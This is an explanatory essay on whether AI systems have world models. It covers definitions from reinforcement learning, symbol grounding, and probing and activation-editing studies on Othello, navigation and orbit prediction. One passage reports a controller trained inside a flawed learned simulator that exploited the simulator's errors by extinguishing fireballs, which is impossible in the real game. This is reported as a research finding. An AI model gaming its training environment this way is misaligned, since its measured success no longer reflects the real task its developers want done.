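# Do poor world models and weak physical integration limit current AI?

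## What is a world model, and what would it mean for AI to lack one?

In artificial intelligence, a world model is a representation of an environment's state and how that state changes, which a system can use for prediction or planning. A chess program that tracks the pieces and works out the position after each possible move has a world model of chess. Meteorologists have a model of the atmosphere. Researchers disagree about whether widely used AI systems have anything comparable for the ordinary world of objects, people and places. Some think the lack of such a model, together with a weak ability to act physically, is the main limit on current AI.

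Part of the disagreement is over the term "world model", which has no single agreed definition, as the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell observes in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*. The informal definitions she collects share the idea that a world model is inside the system and captures causes in a compressed form instead of storing a large set of statistical associations. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards which actions to take, has a more exact definition.

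### States, actions and predictions

The state, written s, is the set of facts about a situation that suffices to determine what can happen next. An action, a, is something the system can do. A world model takes the two together and gives a probability for each possible next state, s′:

p(s′ | s, a)

The survey *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) notes that many reinforcement learning researchers add a function that predicts the reward.

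Suppose a robot has to push a cup towards a person who sits at the edge of a table. The state includes the cup's distance from the edge, its speed, its weight and the slipperiness of the table top. It leaves out the cup's colour, which has no effect on where the cup goes. The centre of the cup stands 12 cm from the edge, and the person can reach it at 6 cm or less. The robot earns 1 point if the cup ends up within reach and loses 20 if it falls. With invented figures, the model's predictions might look like this:

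| Action | Expected slide | Chance of a fall | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One light push | 4 cm (still out of reach) | about 0 | 0 |
| One medium push | 8 cm | 3% | 0.97 − 0.60 = 0.37 |
| One hard push | 14 cm | 80% | 0.20 − 16 = −15.8 |
| Two light pushes | 8 cm | 0.5% | 0.995 − 0.10 ≈ 0.90 |

Using its model, the robot has found that two light pushes are the best option, without breaking any cups. To score that option, it had to apply the model twice, using the predicted result of the first push as the starting point for the second, so any error in the first prediction carries into the second. For this reason, many controllers carry out only the first step of the best plan, then look again and make a new plan. Engineers call this model predictive control, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) treats it as one of the main uses of a learned world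 model.

The robot also needs to look again because it has only observations of the state, such as camera images, and a camera may well miss a thin film of water under the cup. The robot has to estimate what it cannot see. Suppose it starts with a 10% probability that the table is wet, and the first light push sends the cup 6 cm instead of 4. If a slide that long happens 50% of the time on a wet table and 5% of the time on a dry one, Bayes' rule raises the probability of a wet table to about 53% (0.05 divided by 0.095). The cup is now 6 cm from the edge, within reach, and a second push would be a mistake.

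### Explicit models, from 1990 to now

The idea that minds reason with internal models is older than AI. World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026) traces it to Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that people think by running "small-scale models" of reality. Neural-network versions appeared around 1990. Jürgen Schmidhuber writes in *Deep Learning* (2020) that in 1990 he combined a controller network with a "world model" network. The world model learned to predict the consequences of the controller's actions, and the controller used those predictions to plan several steps ahead. Schmidhuber (1991) defined the world model as a module that learns to predict future inputs from earlier pairs of inputs and actions. *Planning with an Adaptive World Model* (Thrun, Möller and Linden, 1990) used the same term for a network that learned about an unknown environment by interacting with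 it, and applied planning through a chain of such models to a robotics application and a pole-balancing task.

In these explicit world models, engineers train a component to predict what follows an action, and the system uses it to choose actions or to learn how to choose them. *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) revived the approach with larger networks and video games. Its system had a vision network that compressed each frame of the game into a short list of numbers, a memory network that predicted the next compressed frame given the action, and a controller that picked the action. For a car-racing game, the vision and memory networks were trained on 10,000 recorded runs of random driving, without any information about the score. The controller, which had only 867 adjustable parameters against nearly 4.8 million in the other two parts, then learned to drive. It averaged 632 points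 using the vision network alone and 906 when it also received the memory network's internal state, just above the 900 that counts as solving the game. The system did not plan ahead in this experiment, since the memory network's internal state already carried enough information about the track ahead.

In another experiment, Ha and Schmidhuber trained the controller to dodge fireballs in a scenario from the game *Doom*, entirely inside the memory network's predictions, before testing it in the real game. The result depended heavily on how much randomness they added to the predictions. With very little, the controller survived for 2,086 of a possible 2,100 time steps in the simulated game, because the simulated monsters failed to shoot, but for only 193 in the real one, which is no better than random play. In other runs the controller found ways of moving that put out fireballs as they formed,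 which is impossible in the real game. More randomness made these errors harder to exploit, and the best controller averaged 1,092 steps in the real game, well over the pass mark of 750, though results varied very widely between attempts. A controller that learns inside a faulty world model also learns the faults, and its score inside the model doesn't show this.

Since then the term has spread to systems with different purposes. World Labs, a company that Fei-Fei Li co-founded to build such systems, sorts them by what they produce. Renderers produce images, simulators produce the state itself (shapes, positions, physical behaviour), and planners produce actions. A good video makes it easy to overlook the difference between an image and a state. In Stanford HAI's *Why Governing World Models Is AI's Next Big Policy Challenge*, Li gives the example of a picture of a new hospital wing that looks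 beautiful but doesn't capture whether the structure is sound. World Labs argues that simulators matter most, though it sells a product of roughly that kind.

The "planner" category makes the term "world model" much broader. Zhu uses "policy" for a system that goes from observations and a task to an action, and a policy need not predict anything about the future. If every robot controller counts as a world model, the claim that AI lacks one is false by definition. The claim can be tested if "world model" has the narrower meaning of a representation of states and how they change.

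### Implicit models and the training of language models

A network may also form a world model as a by-product of learning some other task. Researchers call this an implicit model, and the argument over language models is mostly about whether they contain one.

Developers train a language model in stages. In the first, the network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. An algorithm then adjusts the network's parameters so that the token which really came next gets a higher probability. Developers repeat this over text on the scale of the internet. Afterwards they fine-tune the network on selected examples and apply reinforcement learning, which strengthens the kinds of output that earn a reward. In the first stage, the probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given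 everything before it:

p(x₀, …, xₙ) = p(x₀) · p(x₁ | x₀) · … · p(xₙ | x₀, …, xₙ₋₁)

Cups and gravity appear nowhere in this objective. But a great deal of text describes what somebody saw, what they did about it and what happened then. Zhu points out that a network which learns to continue such records has to learn two things at once. If h is the history so far, a the next action and o′ the next observation, then

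p(o′, a | h) = p(a | h) · p(o′ | h, a)

The first factor is a policy. The second predicts the consequence of an action, so it is a world model like the one in the cup example, except that it uses observations instead of states. One training objective covers both factors.

A network may learn the second factor, or it may learn a shortcut that gives the same answers on familiar text. It will do well at continuing "she pushed the cup over the edge and it" if it internally represents the cup's position and what unsupported objects do, but also if it has stored enough similar sentences. Machine learning systems have often learned such shortcuts. Mitchell recalls a network that learned to classify photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant. It was more likely to answer "malignant" when the photograph contained a ruler, because the training photographs with rulers more often showed malignant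 lesions. Zhu likewise cautions that a network that produces plausible sequences has not necessarily learned the consequences of actions accurately, especially for unfamiliar interventions or over many steps.

An explicit model is easier to check, because researchers can compare its forecast with what happens. For an implicit one, they must look for the state inside the network, often with a probe (a small predictor trained to read a given fact from the network's activations), or infer it from behaviour. The boundary between the two is not sharp. Zhu describes a robot system, Fast-WAM, that learns to predict video and choose actions together. In operation it can skip the video prediction and still perform competitively with systems that generate the future frames. It seems to have benefited from learning to predict, even though it never plans with a prediction.

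### One claim, four questions

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, argues that a network which learns to predict text accurately learns a world model, because text is "a projection of the world". Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, and Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University think language models succeed largely by approximate retrieval from an enormous store of memorised text. LeCun has also proposed a different architecture built around an explicit predictive model. Mitchell describes both positions and cites a 2022 survey in which language-processing researchers split almost evenly on whether a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

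The dispute over whether AI "lacks a world model" involves at least four separate questions, so it has no single yes-or-no answer.

*Does the system represent the state?* After a network reads a story in which somebody moves a cup from the table to a shelf, does anything in its activations correspond to the cup being on the shelf? Systems can represent state to different degrees, and Mitchell borrows a scale from Jacob Andreas of MIT that uses the solar system as its example. A look-up table holds memorised answers to a fixed set of queries. A map shows which planet is nearest the sun. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, shows where the planets will be relative to one another tomorrow. Only a simulator that includes the forces can show how the Earth's orbit would change if the sun were 5% heavier.

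*Does it use that representation in new tasks?* Mitchell describes a program that played the video game *Breakout* very well until researchers moved the paddle a few pixels up the screen, and then its performance collapsed. A person who had learned the game would hardly notice the change, but whatever the program had learned about paddles and balls did not help it when the game differed slightly from its training.

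*Is the representation grounded?* Grounding is the connection between a system's internal representations and the things they represent. A language model might track the cup through the story without a mistake, yet be unable to pick out a cup in a room. Zidan and colleagues object that language models work within text tokens and so lack a grounded understanding of the continuous physical world. This objection is weaker for a board game, where a written list of moves records almost everything that matters.

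*Can the system act on it physically?* A chess program represents the board and rules perfectly but cannot move a physical piece. An older factory robot arm can repeat the same weld all day without representing the car. Success or failure on one question is therefore weak evidence about the others.

### What a robot adds

To act physically, a system needs sensors, actuators and real-time control. The sensors are typically cameras and instruments in the joints that measure the robot's posture. The actuators are motors. The control loop connecting them must run fast enough to respond to events such as a cup starting to tip. Most learning systems do not command the motors directly. Zhu describes a common setup for a robot arm, in which an action is seven numbers: six for the position and orientation of the hand and one for the gripper. A lower-level controller converts these into motor commands.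 This makes learning simpler, but it also puts some of the finer physical detail out of the learning system's reach.

When a robot drops a cup, a poor world model is only one possible cause. The system may have failed to predict that a wet table is slippery. It may have perceived the handle two centimetres to the left of its actual position. Its control may have been too slow or too coarse to carry out a correct plan, or its hardware may have been inadequate, such as a gripper with no sense of touch. Control theory treats several of these as distinct problems. If the system can observe the state and knows the dynamics, it only has to choose actions. If the state is hidden, it must first be estimated, and if the dynamics are unknown, the system has to learn them or learn a policy by trial and error. In one idealised case, with linear dynamics, quadratic costs and Gaussian noise, an engineer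 can design the best estimator and the best controller separately and then combine them. Real kitchens do not meet those conditions, and there poor estimation and poor control can make each other worse.

Some tests can still separate the causes. Researchers can give the robot the cup's exact position, and if it then succeeds, that suggests the problem was perception. They can also have a person control the same arm remotely (teleoperation). If the operator picks up the cup, the motors and gripper were good enough, and the fault lies somewhere in the software. If the operator drops it too, the test provides very little evidence about the robot's world model.

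## Do models trained on text represent the world or only words about it?

A language model trained only on text gets all its information about cups from what people write about them, with no input from cameras or touch sensors. Some researchers conclude that such a model can represent only words and the patterns in which they follow one another. That conclusion rests on a philosophical argument about meaning. Experiments can't settle all of it, but they can show whether anything inside a network corresponds to the things its training text describes.

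### The argument that text cannot supply meaning

In 1990 Stevan Harnad described what he called the symbol grounding problem. Suppose someone who knows no Chinese tries to learn it from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Each entry leads only to more entries, never to a tree or a cup. Harnad was writing about the symbolic AI of the time, in which programs manipulated words and logical expressions by explicit rules. As Coelho Mollo and Millière explain in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), he wanted to know how a system's symbols could have meaning independently of the people who interpret them. Language models compute with vectors (lists of numbers) instead of symbols, but the same problem seems to arise, since the training data relate those numbers only to other numbers.

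Bender and Koller (2020) argue in *Climbing towards NLU* that a language model cannot learn meaning, however much text it processes. They define meaning as the relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate with them, which concerns something outside language. They use "language model" for any system that learns only to predict strings of text. Its training data contain the expressions but not what speakers intend by them, and Bender and Koller hold that expressions alone carry too little information to recover the relation.

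Their best-known illustration is an octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two islanders, A and B, who live on separate islands. The octopus knows no English but is superb at statistics, and it learns to predict how B will reply to A. Then it cuts the cable and impersonates B. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, the octopus cannot build one because it doesn't know what "rope" and "coconut" refer to, but it still passes as B by replying with a vague compliment. When a bear chases A and she asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus cannot give useful advice.

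A second example is a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub, but never on a record of what any program did when it ran. Bender and Koller think it absurd to expect this model to execute a program. They concede that some of the code consists of unit tests, which pair an input with the expected output, and that these give partial grounding to a learner that can recognise them. This seems a large concession, because a network that works out what a piece of code does will predict the expected output in a unit test more accurately, so ordinary training already favours doing so. Much other text also pairs a procedure with its result, such as a recipe followed by readers' comments on how the cake turned out.

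The octopus story also includes the prediction that people will notice a system lacks meaning when they need its practical help in a new situation. In 2019 Bender and Koller prompted GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, with the bear emergency, and it produced the reply "You're not going to get away with this!" By 2023 Coelho Mollo and Millière had pointed out that language models often gave plausible answers to questions about coconut catapults. In their version of the story the islanders may never notice the switch, but whether the octopus's messages mean anything is still in dispute. Better answers cannot settle this dispute, because it is about where meaning comes from.

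### Structure and causal history

One reply is that text preserves some of the structure of what it describes. Red is more like orange than like green, so writers may mention "red" with "orange" more often than with "green". A network that places words from similar contexts close together could then arrange colour words roughly by how similar the colours are.

Structure alone, though, does not determine what a representation refers to. A complete table of distances between cities fixes the shape of a map, but the map could be upside down or a mirror image, and a reader who had never heard of the cities would not know which part of the world it showed. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more generally that indefinitely many networks of representations are internally coherent, so something has to tie at least part of the network to the actual world.

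Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that what a representation is about depends on its causes and history. Smoke carries information about fire because fire causes it, but it represents fire only when some system uses it for that information. A representation must also be capable of being wrong. Certain neurons in the visual part of the brain have the function of detecting edges because evolution selected them for responding to edges, so when one fires with no edge present, it misrepresents. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that some language models are connected to the world in a comparable way. People's dealings with cups shaped what they wrote about cups, and training on that writing shaped the network. They think the case is strongest for models fine-tuned with human feedback, which seems reasonable, since raters can reward an answer for being true as well as for being well written. *Meaning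 and understanding in large language models* (2023) reports that Coelho Mollo and Millière also accept grounding in limited domains without such feedback, and that they decline to say whether any model understands language.

Part of the disagreement comes from two uses of the word "grounding". *Sensorimotor* grounding links a word to sights, sounds and movements within the same system, and a model trained only on text cannot have it. *Referential* grounding links a representation to the thing it is about, and Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that a model can have this link indirectly, through other people. Someone who requires first-hand contact, or access to speakers' intentions, will not be persuaded. The claim about structure has the advantage of being testable.

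### Colour, direction, space and time

The early tests compared a network's internal representations of words with independent measurements of what the words refer to. In 2021 Abdou and colleagues examined colour words in BERT, a language model from Google. Coelho Mollo and Millière report that the structure of these representations corresponded to that of CIELAB, a colour space in which distances match how different two colours look to people. In the same year Liétard and colleagues tried to predict the coordinates of cities and countries, and which countries share a border, from several models' representations. All the models did better than chance, and larger ones did better than smaller ones. In 2023 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark reported that simple probes could recover both the locations of places and the dates of events from Meta's Llama 2 models.

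Patel and Pavlick (2022) tested the problem of the unlabelled map more directly. They built small grid worlds out of text characters, in which the position of one special character stood for a direction such as left or north-east. The models received a few examples that matched words to positions, and then had to name directions that were not in the examples. GPT-3, the largest model tested, could do this even when the researchers rotated the worlds, which makes it unlikely that it had memorised the answers. The smaller models could not. GPT-3 also did well at producing the numerical codes computers use for colours after seeing the codes for a few other colours. If a model already has the right structure, a few links between words and the world may therefore be enough for it to work out the rest. That weakens the octopus argument considerably, because the octopus would need to see only a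 few of the island's objects, such as coconuts and ropes.

Colours and compass points are simple and mostly static, so they show little about whether a network can keep track of a changing situation. Researchers used a board game to test this.

### A network that learned Othello from lists of moves

Othello is played on an 8×8 board with discs that are black on one side and white on the other. A player must place each disc so that it traps at least one opposing disc in a straight line between it and another of the player's discs. All the trapped discs then flip to the player's colour. A square's colour can therefore change many times in a game, while a written list of moves records only where players placed their discs.

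Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on such lists. The vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each playable square. The researchers gave the network no rules, no board and no information about which squares were neighbours. They trained it only to predict the next move in 20 million computer-generated games of random legal moves. On new games, its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training.

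Li and colleagues checked that the network had not just memorised games by training another copy without any game that began with one particular opening move. There are four possible opening moves, so this removed a quarter of all possible games. The new copy's error rate was still only 0.02%. A network trained on roughly 110,000 games between human players had a higher error rate of 5.17%.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to read the board from the network's activations, which are 512 numbers at each of its eight layers after each move. Each probe tried to tell whether a given square was black, white or empty. Linear probes, which can only take weighted sums of the numbers, did badly. Probes with an extra hidden layer did very well, but Melanie Mitchell writes in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* that the paper did not impress her at first, because a powerful enough probe could recover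 the list of moves from the activations and work out the board itself, even if the network did not represent it.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, removed most of this doubt by changing the labels. A linear probe worked almost perfectly when it was trained to classify each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). The earlier labels, black and white, had failed because the players alternate. "Mine" means black on one turn and white on the next, and a linear probe computes a weighted sum, which cannot reverse its reading depending on whose turn it is. The table gives the lowest error per square at any layer. The first three rows come from Li and colleagues and the last from Nanda and colleagues.

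| Network | Labels | Linear probe | Probe with a hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | black, white, empty | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on human games | black, white, empty | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random games | black, white, empty | 20.4% | 1.7% |
| Trained on random games | mine, yours, empty | 0.4% | – |

An error of 0.4% is about one wrong square in every four boards. Mitchell changed her mind after this result, and after she and some collaborators tried and failed to disprove it.

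Finally, Li and colleagues tested whether the network used its internal representation of the board. In a given position, they adjusted the network's activations until the probe read one square differently, for example as black instead of white. They then let the network finish its computation and compared its most probable moves with the legal moves on the altered board, counting each missing legal move and each illegal move as an error. The edit reduced the average number of errors per position from 2.68 to 0.12. It worked just as well for boards that no legal sequence of moves could produce, reducing errors from 2.59 to 0.06. Those boards could not have appeared in training, so memory of similar games does not explain the result.

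Nanda and colleagues got the same effect with a single addition:

x′ = x + αd

Here x is the list of activations, d is the probe's direction for, say, "mine" at the chosen square, and α sets the size of the push. They applied the push at every layer. Flipping a disc left 0.10 errors, and erasing one left 0.02. This is good evidence that this small network has an internal board that affects its choice of moves, even though its training data contained no boards.

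### What a probe cannot show

Without the edits, the evidence would be much weaker, because a probe can find information in a network that the network may not use. For example, a probe reads about three-quarters of the squares correctly from the activations of the untrained network in the table, which has learned nothing about Othello. Always guessing "empty" would be right only about half the time. The probe does better because even random processing preserves some information about the moves.

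A failed probe is equally hard to interpret. Li and colleagues' linear probes failed because the labels were unsuitable, but they concluded that the network did not represent the board in a simple linear form. A researcher who finds no sign of a cup's position in a language model may also have looked for it in the wrong terms. "On the table" and "within reach of the speaker" are different ways to record the same fact, and the model might use either or neither.

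Editing activations gives stronger evidence, though it doesn't show that a network relies on its board representation for every prediction. Nanda and colleagues compared the layer where the full board first became readable with the layer where the correct moves did. From about the middle of the game onwards, the moves were often readable at an earlier layer. When most squares are full, almost every empty one may be a legal move, so a rougher calculation may be enough. But editing the board representation still changed the network's moves late in the game, with 0.112 errors after the edit and 1.988 without it. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network has several ways of computing an answer, only some of which use the board representation.

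Othello is also unusually convenient for this kind of test. Its rules determine exactly which moves are legal on an altered board, so researchers can count the model's errors. If they edited a language model's activations to move a cup in a story from a table to a shelf, they would have no complete list of correct continuations to check against.

### Many local rules

In 2024 student researchers in a programme led by Nanda examined individual units in the network and conjectured that it works out the board using what they called a bag of heuristics. Mitchell describes one of these rules. If somebody has just played on A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the network shifts its representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". This is a sensible guess, since a disc placed at the end of a row has often captured that row, but it is wrong if the move captured discs only in another direction. On the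 students' account, many such rules operate together and sometimes contradict one another, but their combined result is nearly always correct. Mitchell knew of no peer review of the work.

The finding is compatible with the claim that the network represents the board, because the local rules are how it computes that representation. The results of the editing experiments hold regardless of the method of computation. The network still has a representation of the state that is updated after each move and can be used for prediction, which is enough for a world model in the sense used here. But the finding is evidence against the stronger claim that the network learned the rules of Othello in general form. A person who knows the game applies one capture rule to every square and direction, whereas the network appears to have a rule for A4 and would need a different one for A5. Mitchell compares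 it to Ptolemy's system of epicycles, which predicted the planets' positions fairly well with machinery that has no counterpart in the sky. She would not expect such a model to adapt easily to a 10×10 board, and the transfer experiments in the next section test for that kind of weakness.

The model may use local rules because of its architecture. A human player updates the board after each move, up to 60 times in a game. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and Nanda and colleagues note that this one would need as many layers as the game has moves to do the same, but it has only eight. Applying many approximate rules in parallel may be a good solution under that restriction. If so, the result partly reflects the transformer architecture and not just learning from text. A language model that writes out its working is less restricted, because it can update the board one move at a time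 in its text.

Mitchell suspects that people form abstract models because they have limited working memory, processing speed and energy, and live in a complex, changing environment. A network with billions of parameters can store an enormous number of special cases, so it has less need to find the general rule.

### Larger models, images and sound

For larger models, much of the recent evidence is about behaviour. *Can LLMs Acquire Human-Like World Models?* (2026) argues that people build a world model through experience and write sentences that reflect it, and that a network trained on those sentences acquires part of it. In one study it cites, language models predicted the results of neuroscience experiments with an average accuracy of 81.4%, compared with 63.4% for human experts. In another, Xu and colleagues found that models trained on text alone developed stable representations of concepts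 that resembled patterns in human behaviour and brain activity, but they did not conclude that the models had a human-like world model.

The article infers that systems that behave similarly in similar environments have similar internal models. The Othello network is a good reason to distrust that inference. Its moves are nearly indistinguishable from those of a program that applies the rules, but it seems to compute them very differently. Resemblance to human judgements is also ambiguous evidence, because a network trained on human writing should produce similar judgements whether or not it represents anything beyond the writing.

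Text-only models are becoming a special case. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer et al., 2026) uses "LLM" for large transformer-based models that process images, code and commands to other software as well as language. Bender and Koller's octopus argument was not about such systems, and they accept that a model could learn some meaning from text combined with photographs or other data about the world. One of their examples of an impossible task was asking a model trained on text and unconnected photographs to say how many dogs in a picture are jumping. Developers now supply the missing connection for thousands of words at once by training models on images paired with captions, so that a picture and a matching description receive similar vectors. Sound adds similar links, such as one between "shatter" and the noise of a cup hitting a stone floor, which writers rarely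 describe in detail.

Coelho Mollo and Millière deny that adding images makes a difference in principle. They imagine an implant that records everything a person sees, hears and does, and a network trained on millions of these recordings to predict the next few seconds. The network would have as much sensorimotor grounding as anyone could demand, but it would still receive only data that other people had gathered. In their view, it differs from a text model in how much information its data contain about the world, especially about what happens when people act on it. Some evidence suggests that this extra information matters. According to *Can LLMs Acquire Human-Like World Models?*, a comparison of how models and people represent objects found that models trained on both images and text came closer to human judgements and brain activity.

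Video can show what happens after someone pushes a cup at the edge of a table, which a photograph cannot, and a later section looks at what models learn from video. Bender and Koller would add that watching is different from interacting. They cite an experiment in which infants from English-speaking homes learned to tell Mandarin speech sounds apart after brief sessions with a Mandarin speaker, but not from Mandarin television or radio. The experiment is evidence about how children learn, but it is a poor guide to what a network can learn from recordings, because language models have learned English grammar from text alone, which no child does.

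## Do these internal models survive a change of task or circumstances?

The local rules that the Othello network appears to use work in almost every ordinary game, but they might fail if conditions changed. Researchers test whether a network has learned anything more general by changing the task or the circumstances after training and measuring how well it performs.

### Correct directions from an incorrect map

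Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers to give directions in Manhattan. They took the start and end points of real taxi rides, computed routes between them on a map with 4,580 intersections, and wrote each route as a list of compass directions. Without access to the map, the networks learned only to predict the next direction from the start, the destination and the directions so far. One network, trained on shortest routes, found the shortest route for 97% of new trips. A probe could identify the taxi's current intersection from that network's activations 91% of the time.

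Nearly every direction the network predicted was also legal, but the legality of single steps is weak evidence that it had learned the map. Vafa and colleagues show this with a game like Connect Four, played on a grid seven columns wide and 1,000 rows high until the grid is full. A program that picks a column at random has no representation of the board, yet it makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.

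They therefore tested longer continuations, with two requirements. If two sequences lead to the same state, the network must accept the same continuations after both. If they lead to different states, it must accept some continuation after one that it rejects after the other. Suppose two taxis bound for the same hotel reach the same corner, one by going north and then east, the other by going east and then north. The same onward routes are open to both, so a network with a map should accept the same routes for each taxi.

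The table gives the results for two of the networks. The last four columns show the share of trips with only legal directions when the researchers imposed detours by replacing some of a network's directions with random legal ones.

| Training routes | Same state: same continuations | Different states: told apart | No detours | Detours at 1% of turns | At 10% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
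| Shortest routes | 10% | 20% | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Random wandering | 50% | 100% | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% |

The shortest routes averaged about 40 directions. With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, roughly a third of trips would include at least one. Roughly a third failed, so a single detour seems to have been enough, in most cases, to make the network fail.

The second network did far better, probably because its random training routes included streets that no shortest route uses. It also had more parameters and more training data. But a third network, as large as the second, was trained on 31 million slightly varied shortest routes and did about as badly as the first, so the variety of the routes seems to matter more than the amount of data.

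Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed the street map that each network's directions implied. The maps contained streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that could exist only as flyovers. Correct routes with random errors added at the same rate produced a much better map, so occasional slips do not explain these flaws. Vafa and colleagues argue that an incoherent map makes a network fragile. Their results support this only in part, because the incoherent map in their main illustration comes from the network that handled detours well.

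They found a similar gap in language models, using puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues left only one possible seating. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it accepted the same further clues for both only 21% of the time. The best of the eight models, Qwen 1.5 110B, did so 53% of the time.

### Predicting orbits without learning gravity

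In the 17th century Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which made their positions predictable. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with laws that also apply to cannonballs and tides. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a network that can predict orbits has also learned the laws that explain them.

They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict each planet's next position. On new solar systems its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit. Then they fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force between a planet and its star. Newton's law gives this as

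F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. A network that already relied on Newtonian mechanics should have learned to do this from a few examples, but its predictions were poor. To find out what law they implied, the researchers used symbolic regression, in which a program searches for the formula that best fits a set of numbers. Five samples of predictions gave five different formulas, all wrong. In one of them, F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), the force does not depend on distance at all. As a check, the researchers gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a very simple predictor, and the same procedure recovered Newton's law from all five samples.

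The five unrelated formulas suggest that the network's predictions followed no simple law. They don't show that it had learned five strange laws of gravity, because symbolic regression returns a formula for any set of numbers. The force on a planet depends on its mass, but a light planet follows the same orbit whatever its mass, so data on its orbit can't reveal the mass. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by including two known forces from each test system in the fine-tuning data. They also tried pairs of bodies with similar masses, and the results were just as bad.

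The force experiment is a special case of a method they call an inductive bias probe. An inductive bias is the kind of rule a learning system tends to infer when limited data allow many. In the Othello version, the researchers gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, fine-tuned a network on 100 labelled examples, and recorded the labels it predicted for other sequences of moves. They repeated this with 100 sets of labels. No label is correct for a new board, but a network that learns in terms of boards should do well on two measures:

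respecting state = P(same predicted label | same board)

distinguishing state = 1 − P(same predicted label | different boards)

The researchers rescaled both scores so that 0 means no information about the board and 1 is perfect. Both scores are necessary because a network that gives every input the same label respects state perfectly but doesn't distinguish between states.

A transformer trained to predict moves from 20 million Othello games scored 0.70 for respecting state and 0.62 for distinguishing it. A transformer with no earlier training scored 0.71 and 0.84, so by these measures training on the games had not helped. The trained network tended to treat different boards as the same if they had the same legal moves, which were all it had needed in training. This is compatible with the earlier finding that a probe can read the whole board from a similar network, since the network need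 not rely on that board when it learns something new.

Another of their results is more favourable to the network. When they fine-tuned it to identify which colour had more discs, it was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the untrained network. It had evidently learned a good deal about the board that carried over to a new task.

Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on three language models: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions of a planet and the force at 10 of them, and had to supply the force at the other 440. The prompt described the planet and its sun but did not say that the values were forces. The masses are fixed within one solar system, so each force equals a single constant divided by the squared distance. In the sample prompt, one known force is 0.0000291 at a squared distance of 728, which gives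 a constant of about 0.0212. At the last position the squared distance is 657, so the force there must be about 0.0000323.

Most of the models' answers were poor. Newton's law surely appeared many times in the training data of all three, so the models probably failed to recognise that it applied here. The test covered only five solar systems, and the models date from 2025.

### What it took to get from Kepler to Newton

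Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked for the reason the orbit network had failed, and made three changes.

In the first change, Liu and colleagues replaced binned coordinates with continuous numbers. Vafa and colleagues had divided each axis into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate token, like a word. At the start of training, the network represents two neighbouring bins as no more similar than any other two. Liu and colleagues examined the published network and found that it had only partly learned which bins were close together, which makes distances hard to calculate and forces harder.

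With continuous numbers, small errors built up as the network predicted further ahead, and often sent the planet into the sun or off to infinity. The second change was to add random noise to the positions during training, so that the network learned to cope with slightly wrong inputs. It then predicted well, but in Kepler's way, by fitting an ellipse to the earlier positions and continuing the curve.

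Finally, they cut the history available to the network from 100 positions to two. In Newtonian mechanics two are enough, as long as the time step Δt is short:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + a(Δt)²

The acceleration depends on the force at the current position. Two points are too few to fit an ellipse, so the network had to learn the acceleration. A linear probe could read the force from this network's activations with an R² of about 0.999, compared with about 0.9 for the network with the long history.

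So a transformer can learn something close to Newton's account, and the earlier one failed partly because of how the researchers had presented the data. This only partly answers the criticism. Liu and colleagues chose a history of two positions because they already knew the form of the law. They also gave every star the same gravitational pull. The stars in the earlier study had different masses, and a star's pull can't be worked out from two positions, so the two-position network could not have predicted those orbits accurately. Liu and colleagues did not repeat the fine-tuning test, and a probe shows only that the force can be read from the network.

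The network with the long history also predicted orbits more accurately than the Newtonian one. Training rewards accurate prediction, so training alone did not favor Newton's approach over Kepler's. This fits Vafa's claim in MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025) that the study tested whether models had so far progressed from prediction to a world model, not whether they could.

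### An opponent that looks for illegal moves

A network can also fail at the task it learned if someone steers it into unusual situations. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 transformers on lists of chess moves. Those with the largest training sets made legal moves 99.75% to 99.98% of the time in ordinary test games. The researchers then tested the networks against an opponent that had access to their probabilities and always chose the legal move after which the network gave the highest probability to an illegal reply. A single illegal reply counted as a failure.

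A network trained on 10 million games of random moves failed in 97% of its games against this opponent. One trained on 16 million human games failed in about 39% when play began from an opening in its training data, and in 86% when play began after 60 random moves. Some failures are expected in a long game, because a player whose moves are legal 99.75% of the time will make at least one illegal move in about 16% of games that require 70 moves from it. But this accumulation of errors produces a rate far below 97%, and it doesn't explain why the network trained on human games failed so much more often from unfamiliar positions.

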